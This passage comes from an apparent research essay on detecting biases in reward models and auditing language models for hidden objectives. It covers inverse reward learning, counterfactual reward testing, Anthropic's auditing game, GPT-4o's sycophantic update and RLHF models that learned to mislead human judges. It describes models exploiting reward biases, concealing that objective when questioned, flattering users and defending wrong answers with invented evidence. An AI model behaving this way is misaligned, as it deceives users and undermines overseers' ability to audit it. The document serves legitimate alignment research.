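Separating the effects of the instructions and the training would require measuring the habit's rate on the same requests with and without the Nerdy instructions, both before and after training on the Nerdy reward. The difference between the two rates before training would show the effect of the instructions alone, and the change in each rate after training would show what training added. An outsider could measure the rates after training for a public model, but would need an unreleased checkpoint to measure the earlier ones. The habit's concentration under the Nerdy instructions led OpenAI to the right reward, but it is almost useless as a measure of that reward's strength.

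### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Working out an agent's goals from its behaviour is an old problem. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether watching an optimal controller could reveal the quantity it was minimizing, and economists took up similar questions about wages and utility in the 1970s. Machine learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward from behaviour instead of finding behaviour that earns a given reward.

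In its simplest form, the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour has no useful solution, because a reward that gives every action the same score makes all behaviour optimal and so fits anything one might observe. When an agent spreads its choices and takes better actions more often, as a model trained with a KL penalty does, the frequencies indicate how much better one action is than another. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly what remains uncertain about the reward in a setting of this kind, even when the agent's behaviour is known perfectly.

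Their result can be explained by counting. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with ten possible answers each. A reward consists of 10,000 numbers, one for each answer. The model's behaviour supplies only 9,000 independent numbers, because the ten probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1, so one number per prompt is missing. Adding 5 points to every answer to a single prompt does not change the model's behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot reveal whether somebody did this.

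This gap is fairly harmless for questions of style. It prevents comparisons between prompts, such as whether the reward is higher for poems than for recipes, but still allows comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. However, Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the strength of the penalty that keeps the agent's choices spread out. That strength plays the role of β, and an outsider usually doesn't know it.

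The gap matters more when a model is rewarded word by word. Suppose one reward gives a point for "goblin" whenever it follows "little". Another gives the point for "little" and removes it unless the next word is "goblin". Both give "little goblin" one point and "little bird" none, so they lead to the same behaviour, but someone reading the word-by-word scores would conclude that one reward favours goblins and the other favours the word "little". *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule that behaviour determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". The potential is a bonus for reaching a certain point in the text that is subtracted at the next step.

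An outsider also can't infer the reward for outputs that never occur. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that one can change the reward freely for anything the agent has no chance of doing. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, but in practice an outsider who collects 10,000 answers learns almost nothing about an answer that appears once in a million. The reward may contain a large bias there that the samples wouldn't show.

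More data doesn't solve these problems. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinitely many observations. They add that this doesn't matter if all the fitting rewards give the same result for the purpose at hand. Someone who wants to copy a chatbot can use any of them.

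A model's current outputs can't show what the reward favours, because different rewards can produce the same outputs now but lead to different behaviour after a change. Suppose all of a model's playful metaphors are about goblins. A reward for goblins and a reward for playfulness would explain its outputs equally well. If the developer then removed goblins from the training data, a model rewarded for goblins would lose the habit, but one rewarded for playfulness would probably pick up another playful marker. Bogdanovici predicts that OpenAI's models would pick up another marker. The raccoons, trolls and pigeons in the SFT data suggest that the preference was at least broader than goblins.

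Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of one agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant. The rough equivalent for chatbots would be two models trained on the same reward from different starting points. Companies seldom release such pairs, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that the reward was the same.

### Recovering rewards from tuned language models

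Researchers have tried to reconstruct rewards from the outputs of tuned language models, mostly in experiments where they had chosen the reward themselves and could check the result.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, trained two very small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to be less toxic. It then recovered a reward from each by fitting a new one that had to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Training a fresh copy of the smaller model on its recovered reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original reward.

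The test was easier than it sounds, because the researchers knew they were looking for toxicity and much of the fitting seems to have used comments already labeled toxic or harmless. They also saw the ambiguity in practice when they saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards performed similarly well, but some mostly punished toxic sentences while others mostly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because it might reflect the range of human preferences. That seems doubtful, since all eight came from the same data and differ only in when the researchers saved them.

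Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with the ambiguity by estimating a distribution of plausible rewards. They start with a broad distribution and narrow it with five batches of paired answers from before and after tuning. When they trained a model with the average reward estimated from only one batch, its text avoided toxic words but drifted off topic, repeated itself and broke off abruptly. Rewards from later batches didn't cause this. The failure shows that a reward can separate two sets of outputs without capturing what makes text good.

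The distribution also became wider for text unlike the training data, so an auditor could use its width to see where not to trust the estimate. But a narrow distribution can still be wrong, because the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and more data will usually narrow the estimate even if that assumption is false. The method also did less well on helpfulness, a subtler goal. There the recovered reward picked the tuned model's answer in about 73% of pairs, and increasing the model's size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters hardly helped.

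The most impressive results so far are from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. Their method mixes one answer from the tuned model with several from the model before tuning, and trains a separate network to pick out the tuned model's answer. In theory, the network's scores approximate the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models and compared the recovered rewards with the real ones. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. Models trained on the recovered rewards performed almost as well as those trained on the real ones, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons against them.

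Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards could produce the same model and say they need only one that explains the change in behaviour. Their experiment also met most of the conditions that don't hold for "nuanced". They had the exact SFT checkpoint, a single reward, and as many paired answers as they wanted. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79 when they used 5,000 pairs instead of 50,000. An outsider studying a commercial chatbot would have the pairs but not the checkpoint.

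To find out what a recovered reward favours, the researchers split it into thousands of features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to bad answers with high scores. In a model with a bias towards length, they found 22 such features. Eight concerned wordy elaboration, six restatement, five needless caveats and three padding with lists. This is close to what an investigator of style would want, but the search requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so it can explain a known habit but is poorly suited to finding an unsuspected one.

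Rare features cause trouble for all of these methods because the raw log ratio exaggerates them. When Christian and colleagues compared two models' one-word answers, the largest differences included junk that neither model would write. They therefore weighted each difference by the average of the two models' probabilities. When the models were asked what the greatest thing ever is, "Freedom" then ranked highest for Llama relative to Gemma, and "Love" ranked second from the bottom, just above a formatting symbol. The weighting also recovered ten words related to authority whose probability the researchers had deliberately raised through SFT.

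But the same weighting would give a low score to a habit like "nuanced". If it were applied to word frequencies, an 85-fold rise from 0.6 to 51.4 per million would score about 0.0001. A common word that went from 1% of the text to 1.2% would score about 0.002, or 17 times as much, though no reader would notice the change.

A high overall correlation can hide a rare bias in the same way. Suppose a reward adds a full standard deviation to the score of any answer that mentions a goblin, and one answer in a thousand does. A reconstruction that omitted only this bonus would still have a correlation of 0.9995 with the real reward.

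## Testing reward models directly for unknown biases

Anyone who can query a reward model can test it directly instead of inferring what it rewards from a chatbot's answers. They can score both answers in a counterfactual pair, where the answers differ in only one feature. Averaging the score differences over many prompts shows how much that feature changes the score, and showing the same pairs to people reveals whether they prefer the answers that score higher.

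The scoring is easy, but making a pair that really differs in only one feature is hard.

### How a rewrite can mislead

The crudest test compares the reward model's average score for existing answers that have a feature with its average score for those that don't, without pairing them. If the answers with the feature also contain more typos, the difference in scores will partly reflect the typos. It is better to have a language model rewrite each answer to add or remove the feature, but the model often changes other things too.

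In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a feature that should not affect a film review's reward score, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review began "It wsa great to see smoe" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the opening to start with "Great", but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone who compared these two versions would conclude that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

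The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite its own version to start with "It" again. The spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. The two rewrites differ only in their opening, so comparing them correctly shows that the vowel has no effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite to study flattery, jargon and other features.

Double rewriting works if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally with and without the feature. Proofreading probably meets both conditions. But a rewriter might lengthen a text when adding jargon and shorten it when removing jargon, so an effect of length would look like an effect of jargon.

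For several leading reward models, the measured effect of length was much smaller with the double-rewriting correction than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people have measured it.

### Where reward models and people disagree

Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the reward models contradicted the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, a majority of three will choose the other about 35% of the time, so a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would still seem wrong that often. But noise can't explain why the errors lean toward answers with more of a feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models'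 choices and at −0.12 with people's choices.

To find out where this came from, the researchers examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, the answer with the list had won 65.5% of the time, a much larger imbalance than for jargon. They conclude that reward models turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. This is plausible, but a pattern in the data doesn't prove that the model learned its preference from it. Zhang and colleagues removed and added formatted examples and then retrained, which gives stronger evidence, though only for bold type and lists.

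Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models with new training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the losing answer to include it and left the winning answer unchanged. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model that an answer with the feature can be the worse one. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy slightly less often, so the correction overshot. Before trying to correct a reward model's preference for lists, a developer should therefore check whether people share it.

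### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

All of these tests start with a feature that somebody already had in mind. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to come up with the features as well. Their search works as follows:

1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as Python debugging or belief in a conspiracy theory, and a language model generates users' requests for each.
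2. Six open chatbots answer the requests, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model looks at several answers to one request and proposes features that might explain the scores. It sees the scores upside down, so it looks for faults in what seem to be the worst answers, which are really the ones the reward model liked best.
3. A rewriter adds each proposed feature to ordinary answers. The reward model scores the versions with and without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judges, picks the better one. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model favours it and Claude does not.
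4. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and Claude likes least. A language model writes four variations on each, and the testing starts again. After five rounds, the search has tried 320 features per topic.
5. The surviving features go through a stricter test with new requests and three different rewriters. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people would probably not mind.

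They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a standard ranking of reward models. The search found 17 candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of the 17 biases held up in a final test on unseen requests.

The strangest bias was a preference for redundant spaces. The search began with a single answer that contained a typo, which led to the hypothesis that the reward model favors spelling mistakes. It favored neither those nor repeated words, the next variation tested, but it scored answers with extra spaces between words 0.91 points higher. With triple spaces the gain was 0.41 points, although Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The preference appeared in most, but not all, conversational topics that called for plain text.

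A more worrying bias was toward invented facts. Some requests asked about plausible events that had never happened, and the search found that the reward model scored answers higher when they included short, unsourced quotations from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader problem and tested answers with false but believable details about the event. These scored 2.52 points higher on average. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with that advantage would win about 93% of comparisons, but Claude chose the answer with invented details in only 16% of pairs. The bias is hard to notice because a reader who didn't know the event was fictitious would just see a well-informed answer.

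#### Would the search find a bias that is there?

To test this, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model by adding a bonus to the score of any answer with a certain feature. They used three features that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They also added random noise to the scores to imitate everything else that affects them. The language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise nearly drowned out the bonus. It did best when only some of the answers had the feature.

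If the proposals hardly depend on the strength of the signal, the language model may be guessing features that chatbots are known for, which would work here because all three planted features are of that kind. The test also covered only the proposal step, with ten trials per setting, so it doesn't show how often the full search would find something as odd as triple spacing.

The search reports only features that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors, so it will miss any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. For example, in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models chose flattering answers far more often than people did. If Claude also favors flattery, the search will discard it as a candidate.

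To save money, the search also mostly compares a rewritten answer with the original, which is the single-rewrite comparison that RATE warns about. The rewriters are instructed to leave mistakes alone, and using three of them helps, but all three could share a tendency to tidy up. Triple spacing is easy to check, since a few lines of code can add the spaces without changing anything else.

#### Explanations and rubrics

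*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices, so that the search doesn't have to start from scratch for every pair of answers. The explainer first imitates explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes features that might explain a pair's scores, and a rewriter adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. Explanations that move both scores in the predicted direction become the preferred examples in DPO training. For one reward model, this raised the share of explanations that predicted both changes correctly from 32% to 48%. More than half still failed, so the proposals are better treated as hypotheses to test.

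The examples also show why expressing uncertainty in numbers can be a bias. A user says that a model's accuracy should be around 70% and asks what to expect. One answer repeats the figure, and another adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to it. Nothing in the question supports that range, so including it makes the answer seem more careful without adding information.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, a method OpenAI has described for its own reward models. ARGO looks for a rubric, written as a list of criteria in plain English, that makes a language model judge answers as the reward model does. One model writes candidate rubrics, and a second uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when the second's judgements match the reward model's.

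The researchers did this for two reward models, one trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on choices by experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first included "Taking the user's premise as valid rather than questioning it" and a preference for a confident tone. It also gave concrete results a lot of weight, "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. The experts' rubric penalized invented specifics and long menus of options. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so their tastes don't fully explain the differences between the rubrics. A third reward model, for web pages, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons didn't work.

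Judgements based on the rubric matched about 76% of the choices made by the ordinary users' reward model. The other quarter are unexplained, and could easily include the effects of a bias that matters only in rare cases. The rubric may also contain criteria that sound right but have little effect on the reward model's choices, since OpenAI doesn't report testing each one with counterfactual pairs. The rubric is useful as an overview of which qualities a reward model scores highly and how it trades them off against each other.

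### Which biases are easy to remove

*One Bias After Another* tested five public reward models for known and suspected biases, and then tried the same simple correction on most of them. A reward model turns each answer into a long vector of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. To find the direction that represents a feature such as length, the researchers subtract the average vector of short answers from the average vector of long ones and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, the corrected vector is

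h − (p · h)p,

which has no component along p. The score can then no longer depend on that direction, and the rest of the vector stays as it was.

| Bias | What the tests found | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured wordy solutions to mathematics problems, while several newer ones penalized them | Much smaller bias |
| Uncertainty | All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" | Smaller bias in all five |
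| Position | All five favoured options in certain places in a list | Smaller bias in three |
| Agreement with the user | When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right | No reduction without a cost elsewhere |
| Style of particular models | Scores correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of certain language models, at up to about 0.4 | The researchers expect a simple correction to fail |

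The length correction also worked on text unlike the examples used to find the direction. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Applying the length, position and uncertainty corrections together lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Agreement is harder to remove because agreeing is often right, as when a user suggests the correct answer. The direction that represents agreement therefore overlaps with the one that represents correctness, and removing it damages both. Expressions of confidence can also carry useful information. Removing them strengthened the link between a model's preferred level of confidence and its actual accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 in one case, but weakened it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another model.

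Correcting a visible bias in a reward model can reverse the bias instead of removing it. The developers of the newer reward models chose training data to avoid a preference for long answers, but some of these models ended up preferring short wrong answers to long correct ones. Users complain about padding, so a chatbot trained with such a reward model might seem improved even though its rewards were still biased by length.

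Other methods edit the reward model without retraining it. *SteerRM* compares the same text with and without formatting, finds ten internal features that react strongly and consistently to the difference, and switches them off. This raised the average accuracy of six reward models by 7.3 percentage points on the hardest part of a benchmark that controls for style. Most features related to formatting were in the early layers, which handle surface details. This may be why a bias toward formatting is easier to remove than a bias toward sycophancy.

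Retraining on targeted examples can help too, but measuring the benefit requires a control. RewardExplainer trained one reward model to resist the biases it had found, which raised the model's score on a test of such biases from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same number of ordinary comparisons raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra training rather than from targeting the biases. On a second test, the targeted examples mattered more, raising the score from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary comparisons raised it to 70.1%.

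### Scores compared with outputs

Anyone can directly test a public reward model, and most of the studies above used public ones. Only the company can test a commercial chatbot's reward model, unless it gives an outside auditor access. Tests with counterfactual pairs require only the reward model's scores, while methods that edit its internal features also require its weights. For a model trained with DPO, an outsider can test the implicit reward with the same pairs if the developer has published both the final model and the one from before DPO.

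Testing a reward model directly avoids most of the problems that made it hard to infer a preference from the frequency of "nuanced". The tester doesn't need to know β, the number of training rounds or what SFT contributed. The test can also include answers that a chatbot almost never gives. None of the ordinary answers that Wang and colleagues collected contained triple spaces, so even a very large sample of such answers would not have revealed that the reward model rewarded triple spaces.

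Outputs show habits that a reward model's scores can't, including those that don't come from a biased reward, such as habits inherited through SFT. They also show repetition across answers, which a standard reward model can't detect because it scores one answer at a time. It may rightly give a high score to a metaphor about a river, but it will give the same score when that metaphor appears for the thousandth time.

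To check whether a reward model treats groups of users differently, researchers have to change the user's details in the prompt, not the answer. But scores for different prompts aren't comparable. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting answers to both versions of a prompt and comparing them under one version. It found that reinforcement learning made answers more helpful but also increased irrelevant differences between demographic groups, partly because demographic cues affected the reward model's scores. Tests that only have a model choose between fixed options missed some of these differences.

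#### Why a bias in the reward may never surface

A bias in the reward doesn't always reach the trained model. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own findings, since some of the features are very unlike anything a chatbot normally writes. For example, if a chatbot never writes triple spaces, training probably won't reinforce them, even though they score well.

A bias that is clear in a reward model can be much weaker in the language models trained on it, as an experiment with a planted bias shows. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tested whether outsiders could catch a company training on documents it had promised not to use. They put a rare marker in some documents and arranged the feedback so that it favored answers with an odd stylistic flourish, such as a string of emojis, when the marker was present. The reward model learned this clearly and scored the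 flourish about 0.5 points higher when the marker was there. In the language models trained on that reward, the marker raised the log-probability of the flourish by only about 0.1.

The researchers describe this as a transmission of 17% to 23%. The percentage means little by itself because it divides a change in log-probability by a number of reward points, so doubling the scale of the rewards would halve it. Under the formula for the optimum, with β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.48 should change the log-odds by 4.8, which is 60 times the 0.08 measured on one of the two datasets. These models were presumably far from the optimum, perhaps because they produced the flourish so rarely that training had few chances to reward it. The effect also varied widely between training runs. Even when the researchers knew exactly what to look for and accepted false alarms for 10% of the unaffected models,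 they could identify only 60% to 67% of the affected ones.

A reward model's biases towards common features are more likely to pass to the chatbots trained on it. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model to depend less on features such as length and sycophancy, then trained two small chatbots on the original and edited versions. The chatbots trained on the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic, and a language model judged their answers to be about as good. Since only the reward changed, its biases must have caused part of the wordiness and sycophancy.

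An auditor who wants to know which biases matter most should therefore measure how often the reference model already shows each feature, as well as how much that feature raises the reward. Wang and colleagues' final test covered 17 candidates, including praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance as responsible scepticism. A third of ordinary answers on that topic already included such praise, so even if it raised the reward only slightly, training would have many examples to reinforce.

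## Whether visible habits predict hidden biases

An auditor who can score texts with a reward model has little need to guess at its hidden biases from a chatbot's style. Most outsiders have only the chatbot's answers, so what they can infer depends largely on the fifth premise, that a reward with visible errors also has hidden ones. A yellow tint is a reason to check the same developer's models for flattery or a bias towards certain faces only if that premise is true.

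### Three ways the two could be linked

The visible and hidden biases might share a cause. Hurried raters may judge by quick cues, such as confident phrases and compliments. A weak reward model may pick up all sorts of chance patterns, and a low β amplifies all of its slight preferences. If they do share a cause, the two biases should tend to appear in the same models, but removing only the visible one would not change the hidden one.

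Alternatively, one bias might make the other more likely. A model rewarded for a pointless feature could learn something broader, such as doing whatever scores well. In that case, removing the visible feature from the reward before training would also weaken the hidden bias.

The habit might also be evidence only of neglect by the developer, who either did not look for an obvious mannerism before releasing the model or did not mind it. A developer who missed an obvious mannerism would probably miss subtle biases too, but the model may not have any.

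### A model that went beyond its reward

The best evidence that biases can spread comes from a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how they deliberately gave a model a fault and then asked other researchers to find it. They first invented 52 biases that reward models might have. Many are visible quirks, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, giving a country's population in brackets after its name, or recommending films at the end of an answer. Others are omissions that a reader would hardly notice, such as not advising someone to see a doctor.

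Claude 3.5 Haiku was first trained on about 520,000 invented documents, including blog posts, company memos and abstracts, about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered the 52 biases. According to the documents, users did not actually like the features these biases favored. The model was then trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers that exploited 47 of the biases, and then by reinforcement learning, in which another Claude model checked each answer for those 47 and awarded points for them.

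The researchers held out the other five. These were using a colour word in Spanish answers, giving compliments in Chinese answers, not mentioning climate change when discussing the environment, advising people to call the emergency number when discussing law, and ending poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. At least the first three would be hard to notice in a single answer. The reward did not depend on any of the five, and the researchers removed every SFT example that an automatic check flagged as one where any of them could have applied.

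The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After SFT | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The held-out biases rose by 28 percentage points, twice as much as the trained ones. Only five biases were held out, so one or two could account for much of the rise, but two other choices of held-out biases gave similar results.

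The documents accounted for most of the effect. When Marks and colleagues left them out but kept the rest of the training, the held-out biases rose only from 17% to 20%. Whether rewarding some features encouraged the others apparently depended on the model first learning that the features belonged together.

The automatic check had also let through a few SFT examples that showed held-out biases, so the model might have copied them. A version trained without SFT still generalized to the held-out biases, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But reinforcement learning could have accidentally rewarded a held-out bias whenever it appeared in the same answer as a trained one.

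In another test, the model read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, and then answered a question about a different article. The new biases included preferences for em dashes and for the word "nuanced". After the full training, the model was more likely to adopt the preferred feature when the article attributed the bias to reward models rather than to other groups, such as mathematicians or physicists. Models that had never trained on the documents also did this to some extent, and the researchers could not explain why.

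The experiment shows that a model can acquire faults its reward never had, if training rewards it for other faults and it has learned which ones go together. This complicates the fifth premise, because the experiment does not show that a reward with visible errors tends to have hidden ones. The reward ignored the five held-out habits, so they did not come from errors in it. An auditor who tested the reward with counterfactual pairs would have found no error in how it scored those habits.

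It is uncertain whether ordinary chatbots do anything similar. Their pretraining data probably include papers about reward models' bias toward length, lists and flattery, so the chatbots could in principle make the same connection. But the invented documents were numerous, came late in training and named every bias explicitly, which made the connection easier to make.

#### What the audit teams found

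Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The plan was to let them explore freely at first, then tell them about one quirk, the extra verse at the end of poems, and ask them to explain it and list other behaviours with the same cause. That task consists almost entirely of inferring a hidden bias from a visible habit.

| Team | Access | Hours of work, all members | Found the cause? |
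|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Team 1 used one to examine the features active while the model processed a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". One of these features led the team to the invented documents about reward models, which the researchers had mixed into the training data at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the data for the same sentence would have returned one of the documents as the twentieth result.

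All three successful teams found the documents before they needed the quirk about poems, so their success is little evidence on whether hidden biases can be inferred from style. Team 2 did make some use of style, using the model's visible habits to decide where to look inside it. They catalogued strange behaviours, found an internal feature that was active when the model abruptly added a film recommendation, and examined similar features. One of these led them to markers left in the SFT data by mistake, which they used to elicit more odd behaviours. They then listed the behaviours in a prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt concerned reward models.

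A member of Team 3 happened to notice the fictional name "Carlos Mendoza" in a training example, searched the rest of the data for it, and found one of the invented documents. The search worked because the Claude model that wrote those documents kept reusing the same few names. This lack of variety exposed the hidden objective, but only because the team had the training data to search.

Team 4's position was closest to that of the public. It identified fewer than 15% of the model's trained or acquired habits and never found the reason for the extra verse. One difficulty was that it could not rule out a more ordinary explanation, that the developer had trained the model to produce each quirk directly. A quick look at the training data would have shown whether this was true. Team 4 might also have been unlucky, since there were only four teams and a researcher with full access had failed in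 nine hours in a trial run.

#### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model. They used the same documents but replaced the later stages with DPO on pairs of answers that exploited many or few of the biases. The model again extended its behaviour to five held-out biases, but a version that had only SFT on the high-scoring answers did not.

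If that difference is general, a mannerism that a model copied from examples would be a weaker sign of other faults than one that preference training rewarded. But the two experiments don't agree, because the held-out biases in Anthropic's model had already risen from 20% to 34% during SFT. The few mislabelled examples may account for part of Anthropic's figure.

The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective. In one example, a questioner asked the model what was distinctive about its style and then why it gave probabilities both as percentages and as odds. Before the concealment training, its answer attributed this to a bias in the reward models used to train it, but afterwards its answer described the odds as a helpful way of expressing probabilities.

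Simple methods that rely only on conversation then failed almost completely on the replication. Marks and colleagues' model had revealed its knowledge of the biases in 11.4% of attempts when asked to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, but this hardly ever worked on the replication model. Sheshadri and colleagues did find one internal feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases, from needless decimal places to encouragement to vote. The feature also responded to ordinary technical text. Since the researchers ran no game with blinded teams, nobody knows whether an auditor would have recognized its importance.

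### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update with a hidden bias to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

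The update generally did well in the usual automated tests of its behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. The company released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

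The staff's unease partly supports the fifth premise, since a change in style accompanied a bias that every other check had missed. But the staff could not tell from the style what the bias was, and the style may have distracted them from it. Someone who knew only that the tone had changed could as easily have looked for a fault in the model's humour.

Testers' vague unease is also useful as a warning only if it is seldom wrong, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, comments that weird models are common during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, Willison (2025) argues that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its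 testers. That is easy to agree with in hindsight, but a company that held back every model that felt slightly odd might release very few.

#### The changes to the reward

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

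A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without anyone adding a reward for flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points lower than a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 point higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.35 points lower than the plain one's. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.1 points higher, although neither signal's scores have changed. The same change in weights would affect every other feature that the two signals score differently, and tone could well be one of them.

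That would be a shared cause, and it is the most natural explanation for why the testers noticed a change in tone just when the model became sycophantic, but it remains a guess because OpenAI does not say what altered the tone. The company's staff also mentioned causes outside the reward. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

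Neglect also explains part of the episode, since a dedicated test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem whatever the model's tone. The user trial could not replace such a test because, like the new reward, it measured what users liked. If users enjoyed the flattery, it counted in the model's favour in both.

GPT-4o's sycophancy should not count as a successful prediction from the yellow tint that had appeared in its pictures a month earlier. The thumbs signal was new in the April update, so it cannot have caused a tint that people were already complaining about in March. The only public connection between the two problems is that they share a company and a model name.

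### Errors that improve the impression

A flawed reward can also make outputs look better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models that are small and old by today's standards. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

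The researchers trained the question-answering model on two rewards, one from careful evaluators who had worked without a time limit and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs only for passing the two easiest available tests, to imitate how people check code.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after RLHF |
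|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful evaluators | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up by 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. They were also visibly harder to read, but the judges approved more of them anyway.

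Most of this would have reassured an auditor who relied on style. The outputs had fewer obvious faults and more convincing arguments, while the judges became worse at spotting errors. Longer time limits might have reduced the effect, since the judges had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

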